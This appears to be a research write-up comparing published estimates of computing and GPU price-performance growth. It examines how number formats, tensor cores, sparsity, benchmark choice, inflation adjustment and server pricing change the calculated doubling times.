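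Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, plotted instructions per second per dollar but did not publish a growth rate. AI Impacts read an increase of 14.2 factors of ten over 74 years from their data, which gives the 1.6-year doubling time in Epoch AI's survey.

| Series | Measure of speed | Period | Years per tenfold gain | Doubling time (years) |
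|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus 2001 | Linked measures | 1940–2001 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Nordhaus 2002 | Linked measures | 1940–2002 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Nordhaus 2007 | Linked measures | 1945–2006 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Nordhaus 2015 | Linked measures | 1940–2012 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Instructions per second | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Instructions per second | From the 1940s | 5.6 | 1.7 |
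| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | From the 1940s | 7.7 | 2.3 |

The agreement among the first six rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies share data. Nordhaus's 2001 paper drew heavily on Moravec's list of machines. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a dataset that came largely from the same list. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different collection, by John McCallum, but Nordhaus had also used it by 2002.

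### Why the measure of speed changes the slope

Sandberg and Bostrom's two results come from the same collection of computers, but the confidence intervals for their doubling times do not overlap. The interval is 1.6 to 1.8 years for instructions per second and 2.0 to 2.8 years for FLOP/s.

Instructions per second is the clock rate divided by the average number of clock cycles per instruction. It doesn't account for what each instruction does. A computer that switches from 16-bit to 32-bit words can handle twice as much data while its rating stays the same. Nordhaus compared the measure to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute.

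Floating-point speed improved more slowly than instruction rates. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a computer's FLOP/s is proportional to its instructions per second raised to the power 0.89. This would lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 years to only 1.9, even if all the gains had come from faster machines and none from cheaper ones. The rest of the increase to 2.3 years probably comes from differences in which machines and years have a FLOP/s figure.

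Measured growth also depends on the benchmark. Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a set of tests based on ordinary office programs, for 1992 to 2002. Speed per dollar rose at a log rate of 52% a year on WorldBench and 62% on his index, or doubling times of 1.3 and 1.1 years. Both standard errors are 3 points or less, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. He also compared two office benchmarks on the same 30 computers and got 24% and 38%, but those figures cover only 11 months and have standard errors of about 20 points.

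No benchmark weights its tasks by how much people value them. The tasks also change as computers improve. Nordhaus thought this made his estimates too low, if anything, because old machines could not do today's tasks at any reasonable price.

Peak FLOP/s is a chip's speed when every arithmetic unit is busy. Suppose a chip goes from 1 core to 16 over eight years at the same price and clock speed. Its peak speed doubles every 2 years. A program that can spread 90% of its work across the cores runs only 6.4 times as fast, a doubling every 3 years, and a program that can use only one core runs no faster.

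Real CPUs show the same split. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) tracks CPUs from 1998 on two kinds of SPEC score, one for the time to finish a single task and one for the number of tasks finished in a given time. Single-task scores improved more slowly after about 2005, while scores for the number of tasks kept improving at about their earlier pace until around 2015.

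### What the long average hides about GPUs

The way chips got faster changed around 2005, just as Nordhaus's 2007 series ends. Until about 2004, shrinking transistors also cut the power each one used, so makers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. After that, clock speeds stalled and makers added cores instead, an approach that GPUs take much further.

Adding the GPU years would barely change a six-decade average. If price-performance doubled every 1.54 years for 61 years and then every 2.46 years, the doubling time for Epoch AI's general list of GPUs, for another 15, the average doubling time over all 76 years would be 1.66 years. If progress had stopped for those 15 years, the average would still be only 1.9 years. But a forecaster who applied the older rate to the GPU years alone would overstate the gain in price-performance over those years about 12-fold.

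Data errors also matter less in a long series. Nordhaus found that estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. An error that size in the first year of a 61-year series changes the doubling time by only about 0.06 years, but in five years of GPU data it would obscure the trend.

Nordhaus's series also prices the whole computer, while most GPU studies price only the chip or card. In 2005, he noted, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. He estimated that if computation made up all of a computer in 1965 but only a quarter in 2005, leaving out the other parts would raise the yearly fall in price from 45% to 48%. Pricing only the computing parts would therefore make the old trend look even faster, so this difference can't explain why GPU progress looks slower.

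Coyle and Hampton extended the CPU record to 2022 and also considered GPUs and cloud services. They concluded that the cost of computation was still falling quickly, but less quickly than before the mid-2010s. They warned that their CPU prices are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's prices for whole computers.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Some writers argue from the long record that the doubling time has been shrinking for a century, so a fit to recent GPUs underestimates future progress. Moravec (1998) plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 and found that the doubling time had fallen from two years to one within three decades. Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with a chart of calculations per second per $1,000 that bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

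A curve of this kind has an exponential inside an exponential:

ln P(t) = a + b · e^(ct)

The growth rate is then bc · e^(ct), which grows at the rate c. In Moravec's data the doubling time halved in 30 years, so c is about 2.3% a year.

The online post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) argues that a fit to GPUs alone would miss the jump to the next technology, because each computing technology starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens until another replaces it. The post adds one gaming card, AMD's RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart and estimates a current doubling time of 0.93 years. It forecasts a roughly 1,000-fold gain by 2030, compared with about tenfold from an ordinary exponential trend.

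The 1,000-fold figure is higher than the post's own assumptions imply. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives about a 180-fold gain in seven years, or about 290-fold if the doubling time shrank at Moravec's rate. The writer described the curve as fitted by eye and the forecast as rough.

The statistical evidence against a constant growth rate is stronger. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested six long series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed and rejected simple exponential growth in all six. But rejecting a constant rate doesn't establish a steadily rising one. In Nordhaus's data, costs were almost flat until 1944 and then fell quickly. A smooth curve fitted to both periods would show a gradually rising growth rate even if the rate changed only once.

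After 1945, Nordhaus's doubling times lengthen from 1.5 years to 3.2, drop to 0.9 and rise again to 1.1. According to the post, an exponential forecast made at any point in the past century would have proved too low after a decade or more. But by Nordhaus's figures, projecting the 1955–1965 rate forward from 1965 would have overestimated price-performance in 1985 about 15-fold.

### Which machine and which number format

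The upward bend also depends on which machine represents each date. Kurzweil's early points are complete computers, but the RX 7600 is a $270 card that needs a computer to run it. If that computer cost $500, the two together would have about a third of the card's price-performance. Choosing a typical machine for the early years and the one with the best price-performance for the last year would steepen the curve, just as a change in the mix of chips steepens a GPU trend.

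The sources of the points are also hard to trace. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the data behind a later version of the chart, which runs to 2010, or tell whether Kurzweil had adjusted it for inflation. The source list for the 2005 version, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes web chronologies, a magazine article and pages about individual computers.

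The choice of number format can move the last point on the chart further than the choice of machine. The post's table gives Nvidia's H100 3,958 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format. A commenter objected that this figure assumes half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, and counts only the tensor cores. The H100's ordinary FP32 speed is about 67 trillion operations per second. The same chip at the same price can therefore appear at two points 59-fold apart, a gap equal to almost 15 years of progress if performance doubles every 2.5 years. Early computers had no such choice, so using the highest figure only for recent chips bends the curve upwards.

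Another commenter, a former chip designer, pointed to Wikipedia's list of the cheapest FLOP/s. On that list, price-performance improved 100-fold in the 6 years from 1997, again in the next 9 years, and again in the 11 years up to the RX 7600. The doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. This is the opposite of the trend the post predicts, even though the series ends with the card the post uses. However, AI Impacts considered the list dubious and could not confirm its 2015 entry, which was more than ten times cheaper than any price it could find.

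Commenters also objected that chips face physical limits, because erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy and transistors can't be smaller than atoms. The writer replied that the curve tracks price, so cheaper manufacturing could continue it without faster chips. That is true up to a point, but if Nvidia's customers pay about four times the production cost, selling at cost would supply only two of the ten doublings in a 1,000-fold gain.

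Moravec's accelerating curve has also fit later data poorly. Extended to 2013, the middle of the period that Epoch AI's general list covers, it gives a doubling time of about 0.7 years, but the measured figure for that list is 2.5 years. Progress has also been slower than the post's own forecast. A doubling every 0.93 years implies at least a 4.4-fold gain from late 2023 to late 2025. Epoch AI's spending-weighted average rose 2.6-fold over those two years, though it reflects the chips buyers chose, not the best chip available.

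Individual technologies do flatten, as clock speeds did in 2004, so a defender of the long-run curve can argue that GPUs are flattening and the next technology has yet to arrive. But the curve doesn't show what that technology will be or when it will arrive, so it gives a forecaster no reason to expect one before 2030.

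## How the choice of number format changes the result

The number format alone can change a doubling time about threefold. AI Impacts gives the most direct evidence, because it used one method to fit three trends that measure speed differently. The first uses FP32 speed, and the second uses FP16 speed on a chip's general-purpose units. The third uses the same FP16 data but substitutes tensor-core speed for chips that have tensor cores.

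| Arithmetic counted | Years per tenfold gain, launch prices | Doubling time (years) | Years per tenfold gain, market prices | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 17 | 5.1 |
| FP16, general-purpose units | 8 | 2.4 | 10 | 3.0 |
| FP16, including tensor cores | 4 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The trends rank in the same order by doubling time at launch prices and at market prices. At market prices, the 95% interval for the FP16 doubling time is 2.6 to 3.3 years without tensor cores and 1.2 to 1.6 years with them.

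The two FP16 trends cover the same years, so the gap between them comes from the tensor cores. The gap between FP32 and FP16 is harder to interpret because the trends also cover different years. In the launch-price data, the FP32 trend starts in November 2007 and the FP16 trends start in September 2014. All three end in January 2020.

### How a single jump becomes a fast trend

AI Impacts suspected that FP16's faster improvement was a temporary catch-up. Chip space is limited, and makers had begun to give more of it to FP16 arithmetic. AI Impacts also estimated that GPUs with tensor cores offered about 3.2 times as much FP16 speed per dollar as existing GPUs.

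A jump like this happens once, but a fitted line spreads it over the whole period. For evenly spaced data, it adds this much to the fitted growth rate:

added doublings per year = 6 · f · (1 − f) · s / T

Here T is the length of the period in years, f is the fraction of the period before the jump, and s is the size of the jump in doublings. The effect is largest when the jump falls midway through the period, and shrinks as the period gets longer.

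Suppose that hardware doubles in price-performance every 2.5 years and that a new format brings a one-time eightfold gain, or three doublings, halfway through the period:

| Length of period (years) | Fitted doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2.0 |
| Any period that starts after the jump | 2.5 |

The formula accounts for nearly all of the tensor-core result. AI Impacts' FP16 data cover 5.3 years, and the first chips with tensor cores arrived between mid-2017 and late 2018. A 3.2-fold jump three to four years into that period would shorten the doubling time from 2.4 years to between 1.1 and 1.3 years, which is consistent with the published figure of 1.2 years.

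A smaller jump could explain the gap between FP32 and ordinary FP16. Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, ran FP16 at twice its FP32 speed. A single doubling anywhere in the middle three-fifths of the period would be more than enough to shorten the doubling time from 3.8 years to 2.4. So neither FP16 trend is good evidence that price-performance was improving at a permanently faster rate.

### Why Epoch AI found no gap

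Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, had both a price and an FP16 speed for 91 of them. FP16 price-performance doubled every 2.30 years among those 91, compared with 2.46 years for FP32 across all 470. The difference was not statistically significant.

Much of the apparent conflict between Epoch AI's FP16 result and AI Impacts' comes from comparing different kinds of arithmetic. Epoch AI compared its result with AI Impacts' tensor-core trend, which it listed as doubling every 1.8 years, although AI Impacts' own figures convert to between 1.2 and 1.5 years. Epoch AI's FP16 speeds almost certainly leave out tensor cores, because speed alone doubled only every 2.9 years among the 91 GPUs. The matching AI Impacts figure is 2.4 years, for general-purpose FP16 at launch prices, which is nearly the same as Epoch AI's.

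AI Impacts and Epoch AI disagree about the doubling time for FP32 price-performance, which AI Impacts put at 3.8 years. The gap comes mostly from which chips they measured rather than from number format, since AI Impacts tracked the best value available and Epoch AI fitted a trend to every chip in its dataset.

Epoch AI's result is also weak evidence that the two formats improve at the same rate. The 95% interval for the FP16 doubling time runs from 1.69 to 3.62 years, so FP16 could be improving much faster than FP32 or noticeably slower. Few GPU makers published FP16 speeds before 2014, so the FP16 fit covers about half as many years as the FP32 fit.

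While cleaning its data, Epoch AI also dropped the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs because they were about 60 times lower than the same chips' FP32 speeds and looked like errors. Dropping them was reasonable even if they were correct, because anyone who owned such a card would have run the calculation in FP32.

Epoch AI attributed AI Impacts' faster tensor-core trend to a small sample, counting only nine data points, which it considered too few for a reliable estimate. The objection is fair, but a larger sample from the same five years would also have shown a jump, because tensor cores made FP16 matrix arithmetic much cheaper.

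### What makes tensor cores so fast

In its 2023 study, Epoch AI compared each chip's speed in newer formats, such as INT8 and INT4 (whole numbers stored in 8 and 4 bits), with the same chip's general-purpose FP32 speed. It left out chips that were no faster in the newer format, so its averages describe only hardware with dedicated support for that format.

| Format on tensor cores | Average speedup over FP32 | Equivalent years of FP32 progress |
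|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 5 | 5.3 |
| FP16 | 8 | 6.9 |
| INT8 | 13 | 8.5 |
| INT4 | 18 | 9.6 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's finding that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. Epoch AI describes the speedups as worth 3 to 9 years of progress, slightly less than its doubling time implies. It had figures for only 7 to 10 chips in each of the first three formats and published no growth rates for those formats.

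Using fewer bits accounts for only part of the gain. The H100's tensor cores run at 495 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 990 trillion in FP16, so halving the bits doubles the speed. Its general-purpose units run at 67 trillion in FP32, so moving from them to the tensor cores gives a 7.4-fold gain without changing the number format.

Most of the advantage of tensor cores comes from doing more work with each instruction. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, gives energy figures for an older manufacturing process. One FP16 multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its inputs takes another 30. A tensor-core instruction has the same 30-picojoule overhead but uses about 110 picojoules for arithmetic. If it performs 64 multiply-adds, as on the first tensor cores, the energy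 for each falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2.

The gain did not all come at once. Epoch AI's hardware data show that tensor cores kept pulling ahead of the general-purpose units on the same chips:

| Nvidia chip | Release | General-purpose FP32 (trillion FLOP/s) | Tensor-core FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 312 | 16 |
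| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 31 |

Tensor-core speed rose 20-fold in eight years while general-purpose speed rose fivefold, so a single jump in 2017 doesn't explain the whole difference. Nvidia has since made several further gains by devoting more of each chip to tensor cores and by improving the cores. The first method has a limit, because tensor cores can't take up more than the whole chip.

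### Whether to combine the two kinds of speed

Del Sozzo and colleagues combine general-purpose and tensor-core speeds in one series. They use the general-purpose speed for older chips and the tensor-core speed for chips whose tensor cores support the format, starting in 2017 for FP16 and 2020 for FP32. They never add the two speeds, because a chip can't reach both peaks at once.

The FP16 series also includes chips released before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware and could only emulate FP16 in software. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore use those chips' FP32 speeds. This is a sensible estimate of what the chips could do, but it means the FP16 trend includes both the change from 32 bits to 16 and the arrival of tensor cores.

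By the formula for a one-time jump, an eightfold gain in 2017 would add roughly 0.25 doublings a year to a trend fitted from 2007 to 2025. The published FP16 trend is 0.49 doublings a year, so the jump could account for about half of it. Without the jump, the doubling time would be about 4 years instead of 2.0.

The FP32 series also changes format, though less obviously. Nvidia's tensor cores use TF32, a 19-bit format with about the same precision as FP16, instead of ordinary FP32. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat TF32 and FP32 as the same, so their figure of 31.3% annual growth in FP32 price-performance comes from comparing 32-bit arithmetic on older chips with 19-bit arithmetic on newer ones.

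Their main reason for combining the speeds is that general-purpose units and tensor cores compete for space on the chip, so a maker can give up some of one to get more of the other. A series that tracks only one kind misses this tradeoff. For example, general-purpose FP32 speed fell from 67 trillion FLOP/s on the H100 to 62 trillion on the B200, a Blackwell chip, while tensor-core FP16 speed more than doubled. A series of general-purpose speeds would show a decline, although most buyers wanted the chip for matrix arithmetic.

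Epoch AI, which reports speeds separately for each number format, finds that the FP16 speed of machine-learning hardware grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues report 62%. Differences in how they count tensor cores explain only some of the gap, because they also cover different chips. The comparison per dollar is less informative because Del Sozzo and colleagues list Epoch AI's growth as 30% a year for both FP16 and FP32, apparently using one published estimate twice.

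There are good arguments for separate series. Our World in Data uses FP32 for every GPU so that it can compare old and new hardware on the same basis. A combined series also overstates progress for programs that don't use matrix arithmetic, because they can't use tensor cores.

A third argument is that a new format doesn't help AI developers until they adopt it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* found that FP16 and BF16, another 16-bit format, were each used in half of model training after about three years and became the default within five. Epoch AI expects FP8, an 8-bit format, to become standard around 2028. A trend based on chip release dates therefore counts each gain several years before most developers benefit from it.

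Epoch AI doesn't fully separate tensor-core speeds from general-purpose speeds. Its FP16 series is supposed to exclude tensor cores, and it lists the H100 at 130 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of the general-purpose units. But it lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion, its tensor-core speed. The series therefore shows a 17-fold gain between two chips released 18 months apart, and the 36% growth rate is probably too high for general-purpose units. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and smaller formats adding to that.

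The combined series better describes what buyers of AI chips have gained. Separate series are safer for forecasting, because the forecaster must then state how much more improvement to expect from new formats and larger tensor cores.

### Skipping zeros

Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have also been able to skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity support. This can double the peak speed, but only if at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. Developers have to prepare a model to fit this pattern, and not every calculation allows it.

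Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore report results with and without sparsity:

| Format | Growth in speed per dollar without sparsity | With sparsity | Doubling time without (years) | Doubling time with (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 40.8% | 49.7% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| FP32 | 31.3% | 39.6% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The effect is large for a feature that can at most double the speed of recent chips. The formula for a one-time jump predicts that a doubling of speed in 2020 would shorten the FP16 doubling time from 2.0 years to 1.8. The fitted doubling time is slightly shorter than that, perhaps because the list has more chips from recent years.

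Speeds without sparsity are the better default because they apply to any matrix calculation. Mixing sparse and non-sparse speeds is worse than using either alone. Older chips have no sparse speed, so a trend that switches to sparse speeds in 2020 includes a doubling that many users never get.

### What total processing performance corrects

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves TPP unchanged. The US government uses TPP in its export rules for AI chips. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, those rules take a chip's highest TPP in any format and exclude sparsity.

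| Chip and arithmetic | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Bits | Speed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, general-purpose FP32 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| H100, tensor-core FP16 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |
| H100, tensor-core INT8 | 1,980 | 8 | 15,840 |
| B300, tensor-core FP16 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 |
| B300, tensor-core FP8 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B300, tensor-core FP4 | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 |

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, which removes the benefit of shorter numbers. The H100's tensor cores, for example, get the same TPP in FP16 and INT8. TPP still includes the benefit of the tensor cores themselves, which score more than seven times as high as the H100's general-purpose units. Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017, so a TPP trend that starts earlier includes the jump they caused. Epoch AI's 2026 trend avoids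 this by starting in 2023.

The B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, rather than the usual two times, so its TPP is about 56% higher in FP4 than in the other formats. Because TPP uses the highest result across formats, the B300's score depends on a format that few developers yet use for training.

The choice of number format affects Epoch AI's headline growth rate. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at about 200 times the P100's performance, which matches the GB300's speed in FP4. NVIDIA gives 15,000 trillion FP4 operations per second without sparsity for Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's GPU. Multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 60,000, compared with about 300 for the P100. In FP8 the GB300 would score 40,000, about 130 times the P100's score and the same as the GB300's cheaper predecessor, the GB200.

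In FP8, the GB300's price-performance would fall from 2.33 times an H100's to about 1.55 times, below the GB200's 1.76. Refitting Epoch AI's spending-weighted trend with that one change lowers growth from 49% to 40% a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.1 years. Much of the apparent improvement in late 2025 therefore depends on whether buyers can use FP4.

There is some evidence that lower-precision number formats can speed up training. NVIDIA reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra chips using its own version of FP4 finished a standard training test, with a 405-billion-parameter model, 1.9 times as fast as its earlier FP8 entry. But real gains are usually smaller than the peak speeds suggest. In NVIDIA's test of a smaller model on the GB200, training ran 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 and 1.59 times as fast in FP4, while the peak speeds would suggest 2 and 4 times.

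TPP can also be too strict for some users, because no fixed weight per bit suits everyone. It counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 operation, but the two are worth the same to a developer whose model works just as well in FP4. For that developer, TPP understates progress by a factor of four.

### Huang's law

The fastest well-known trend is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which describes chip speed and leaves out price. Epoch AI used an early version, a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. According to IoT World Today, Huang claimed at a 2024 event that speed had risen 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the Pascal generation in 2016 to 20,000 trillion on Blackwell, which is a doubling every 0.8 years.

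The two speeds are for different arithmetic. The first is the P100's in FP16, and the second is Blackwell's in FP4 with sparsity. The gain shrinks as the comparison becomes more consistent:

| Comparison, 2016 to 2024 | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 against FP4 with sparsity | 1,050-fold | 0.8 |
| FP16 against FP4 without sparsity | 530-fold | 0.9 |
| FP16 for both chips | 130-fold | 1.1 |
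| FP16 for both, per inflation-adjusted dollar | 28-fold | 1.7 |

The last row assumes that a GB200 cost 4.7 times as much as a P100 in constant dollars, as Epoch AI's price estimates imply. Even this figure overstates progress, because the comparison starts with the last major Nvidia data-centre chip before tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues also object that Huang's version uses only five chips or generations, and that chipmakers can't shorten number formats indefinitely.

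Nvidia's own accounts show how much of the gain came from number formats. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an Nvidia blog post, reports Dally's breakdown of a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. Dally later extended the breakdown to a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, from the K20X in 2012 to the B200 in 2024:

| Source of the gain | Ten years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 |
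| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chips | — | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Larger chips cost more, so the twofold gain from using them would shrink or disappear when measured per dollar. Better manufacturing, once the main source of progress, produced only a threefold gain in 12 years.

TPP would remove only part of the gain from number formats. Dally credits them with a 32-fold gain, but FP4 numbers are only eight times shorter than FP32 numbers. The gain is larger than the reduction in length because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. Using TPP and excluding the gain from sparsity reduces the 5,000-fold gain to about 320-fold, or a doubling every 1.4 years, before dividing by price.

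Merritt reports that Dally expects Huang's law to continue, partly through even simpler number formats and more sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past rates will last, because they see lower precision as a short-term source of gains. They have the stronger case on number formats, because Nvidia halved the number of bits three times in 12 years, from 32 to 4, and can halve it only twice more before each number is a single bit.

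## Inflation adjustment and what the price includes

A researcher calculating GPU price-performance has to decide which year's dollars to use and how much of the surrounding computer to include in the price. Either decision can change the doubling time calculated for the same chips.

### The deflator rule

To adjust a chip's price for inflation, a researcher multiplies it by the ratio of a price index at a fixed base date to the index at the chip's release. A chip that cost $5,000 in 2016 cost about $6,700 in 2025 dollars, so the adjustment cuts its price-performance by about a quarter, while a chip released in 2025 is unaffected. Because the adjustment lowers the price-performance of older chips more, it steepens the trend.

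If I(t) is the price index at time t and T is the base date, then

P_real(t) = P_nominal(t) × I(t) / I(T)

ln P_real(t) = ln P_nominal(t) + ln I(t) − ln I(T)

The last term is the same for every chip, so the choice between, say, 2019 and 2025 dollars affects only the level. The slopes of the other two terms add:

β_real = β_nominal + π

Here π is the inflation rate of the chosen index, as a log rate fitted to the same dates as the chips.

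Epoch AI's spending-weighted series provides a check, because Epoch AI reports its growth as 45% a year in nominal dollars and 49% in real ones. The log rates are 0.372 and 0.399, so π should be the difference, about 2.7% a year. The same data allow a second check on a single chip, Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI assumes one price for the chip throughout, yet its relative price-performance rises from 4.19 in early 2024 to 4.38 in late 2025. Only the inflation adjustment can cause that rise, which works out to 2.6% a year.

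Inflation adds the same amount to every growth rate, so it matters more when growth is slow:

| Nominal doubling time (years) | Real, with 1% inflation | Real, with 2.7% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Adjusting for inflation shortens a doubling time by an amount roughly proportional to the square of that doubling time. At 2.7% inflation, a 2.5-year doubling time falls by about 0.2 years and a 5.1-year one by about 0.8 years.

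### What each study did

| Estimate | Dollars | Price index | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2020 | 2019 | Consumer prices | The GPU or card |
| Epoch AI 2022 | Not stated | Not stated | The GPU or card |
| Epoch AI 2023 | Real | Not named | The chip over two years, or rent less 40% |
| Rahman 2024 | October 2022 | Data-industry producer prices | An eighth of an eight-GPU server |
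| Our World in Data 2025 | 2024 | Consumer prices | The GPU or card |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues 2026 | Nominal | None | The GPU or card |
| Epoch AI 2026 | Late 2025 | Consumer prices | The card or module |

The 5.1-year doubling time from AI Impacts is adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose about 1.6% a year between 2011 and 2020, so the same data without the adjustment would give about 5.8 years.

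Del Sozzo and colleagues kept nominal prices to make their results comparable with other price studies, and left the choice of inflation index to the reader. Consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year from 2007 to 2025. Adjusting for that shortens their doubling times from 2.0 to 1.9 years in FP16 and from 2.5 to 2.3 years in FP32. Putting both studies in real dollars slightly widens the gap between their FP32 doubling times, from 2.6 to 2.8 years, so inflation can't explain why they disagree.

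It is unclear whether Epoch AI's 2022 study adjusted prices for inflation. The text never mentions inflation, and the merged price data are not public. The adjustment would make little difference, though. Consumer prices rose about 2% a year from 2006 to 2021, so if the study's 2.46-year doubling time is nominal, the real one is about 2.3 years, which is still inside the study's 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Launch prices in the study also rose about 2% a year, as nominal prices would if GPUs only kept pace with inflation. This weakly suggests that the figures are nominal, but real prices could also have risen.

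A forecaster also has to use the same kind of dollars, nominal or real, for the price-performance trend and the budget. Someone who projects spending in nominal dollars but uses the real growth rate of 49% a year instead of the nominal 45% will overstate the growth in computing power by about 2.8% a year, or about 30% over ten years.

### Why an industry index shrinks progress

For the 2024 estimate, Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry to adjust each GPU's price from its release date to October 2022 dollars. A producer price index measures the prices companies charge for their output, whereas the consumer price index measures what households pay.

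Epoch AI didn't specify the exact series, but the likely candidates have risen slowly. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2024) for data processing and related services rose from 100 in December 2003 to 115.7 in November 2024, or 0.7% a year. A closely related series, the bureau's *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) for data processing and hosting, rose from 100 in December 2000 to 122.7 in April 2026, or 0.8% a year. By comparison, the bureau's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) rose from 100 in 1982–84 to 324 in December 2025, or about 2.8% a year.

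Part of the difference probably comes from falling hardware prices. If hardware makes up 10% of the cost of a data-processing service and gets 20% cheaper in a year, while wages and other costs rise 3%, the service's total cost rises by only 0.7%. Long contracts or strong competition could also hold prices down.

Deflating by a price index that includes falling computing prices cancels some of the progress a researcher is trying to measure. If the index tracked only the price of GPU speed, it would fall exactly as fast as speed per dollar rose, so π would equal −β_nominal and real price-performance would not grow.

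The choice of index has a moderate effect on Rahman's result. From October 2016 to October 2022, the first data-processing index rose 7% and consumer prices rose about 23%. If the GPUs on the list span those six years, the 30% yearly growth becomes:

| Adjustment | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2.8 |
| Data-processing index | 30% | 2.6 |
| Consumer prices | 33% | 2.4 |

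Consumer prices are the better default for adjusting price-performance for inflation because they measure what a buyer gives up to get a chip, and GPUs have little influence on them. Our World in Data chose them for the first reason, but in its explanation, which is about spending on AI, it said a price index for AI goods and services would have been preferable if one existed. That is correct for spending, because dividing total spending by the price of AI goods gives the quantity bought, but using such an index for price-performance would remove much of the trend.

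### The Our World in Data series

Our World in Data's chart is probably the easiest of these series to find, but it doesn't include a growth rate. Its data file, *Computational performance per dollar* (2025), covers 51 chips, from gaming cards to data-centre GPUs. Nvidia made 47 of them, AMD three and Huawei one. Epoch AI compiled the underlying data and took some release prices from news coverage and price archives.

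Our World in Data updated the series in October 2025, but the latest chip in it is AMD's MI300X, from December 2023. The series therefore contains none of the Blackwell chips that produced most of the growth in Epoch AI's spending-weighted average. A line fitted to it would describe FP32 progress from 2008 to 2023.

Our World in Data adjusts prices with a yearly average of the consumer price index, so chips released in January and December of the same year get the same correction. When inflation is 8%, this misprices chips by up to about 4%, which is negligible compared with the 30-fold differences between chips on sale at the same time.

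### Adding the server

Rahman took the price of a DGX, Nvidia's own server, at each GPU's release and divided it by eight. That price also covers processors, memory and the links between the GPUs.

Let m be the server's price per GPU divided by the price of the GPU alone. A constant m changes only the level. If m grows at a log rate of μ a year, then

β_server = β_chip − μ

Cottier and colleagues calculated m for three Nvidia GPUs from prices near release, and give an approximate figure for a fourth:

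| GPU | Release | Server price per GPU / GPU price |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1.54 |
| V100 | 2018 | 1.69 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.66 |
| H100 | 2022 | About 1.4 |

The price of a whole server relative to its GPUs rose from the P100 to the A100, so using server prices would lower yearly growth in price-performance by about 2 percentage points. That relative price fell from the P100 to the H100, which would raise yearly growth by about 1.5 points. The H100 figure is the least reliable because its cost breakdown counts the switches connecting the GPUs as part of the GPUs. On this evidence, including the rest of the server barely changes the growth rate, and even the direction of the change is uncertain.

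The server therefore can't explain the rise in Epoch AI's headline rate from 30% to 49% a year, because m would have had to grow from 1.54 to about 3.5 in six years. Switching to consumer prices explains only about 3 of the 19 percentage points.

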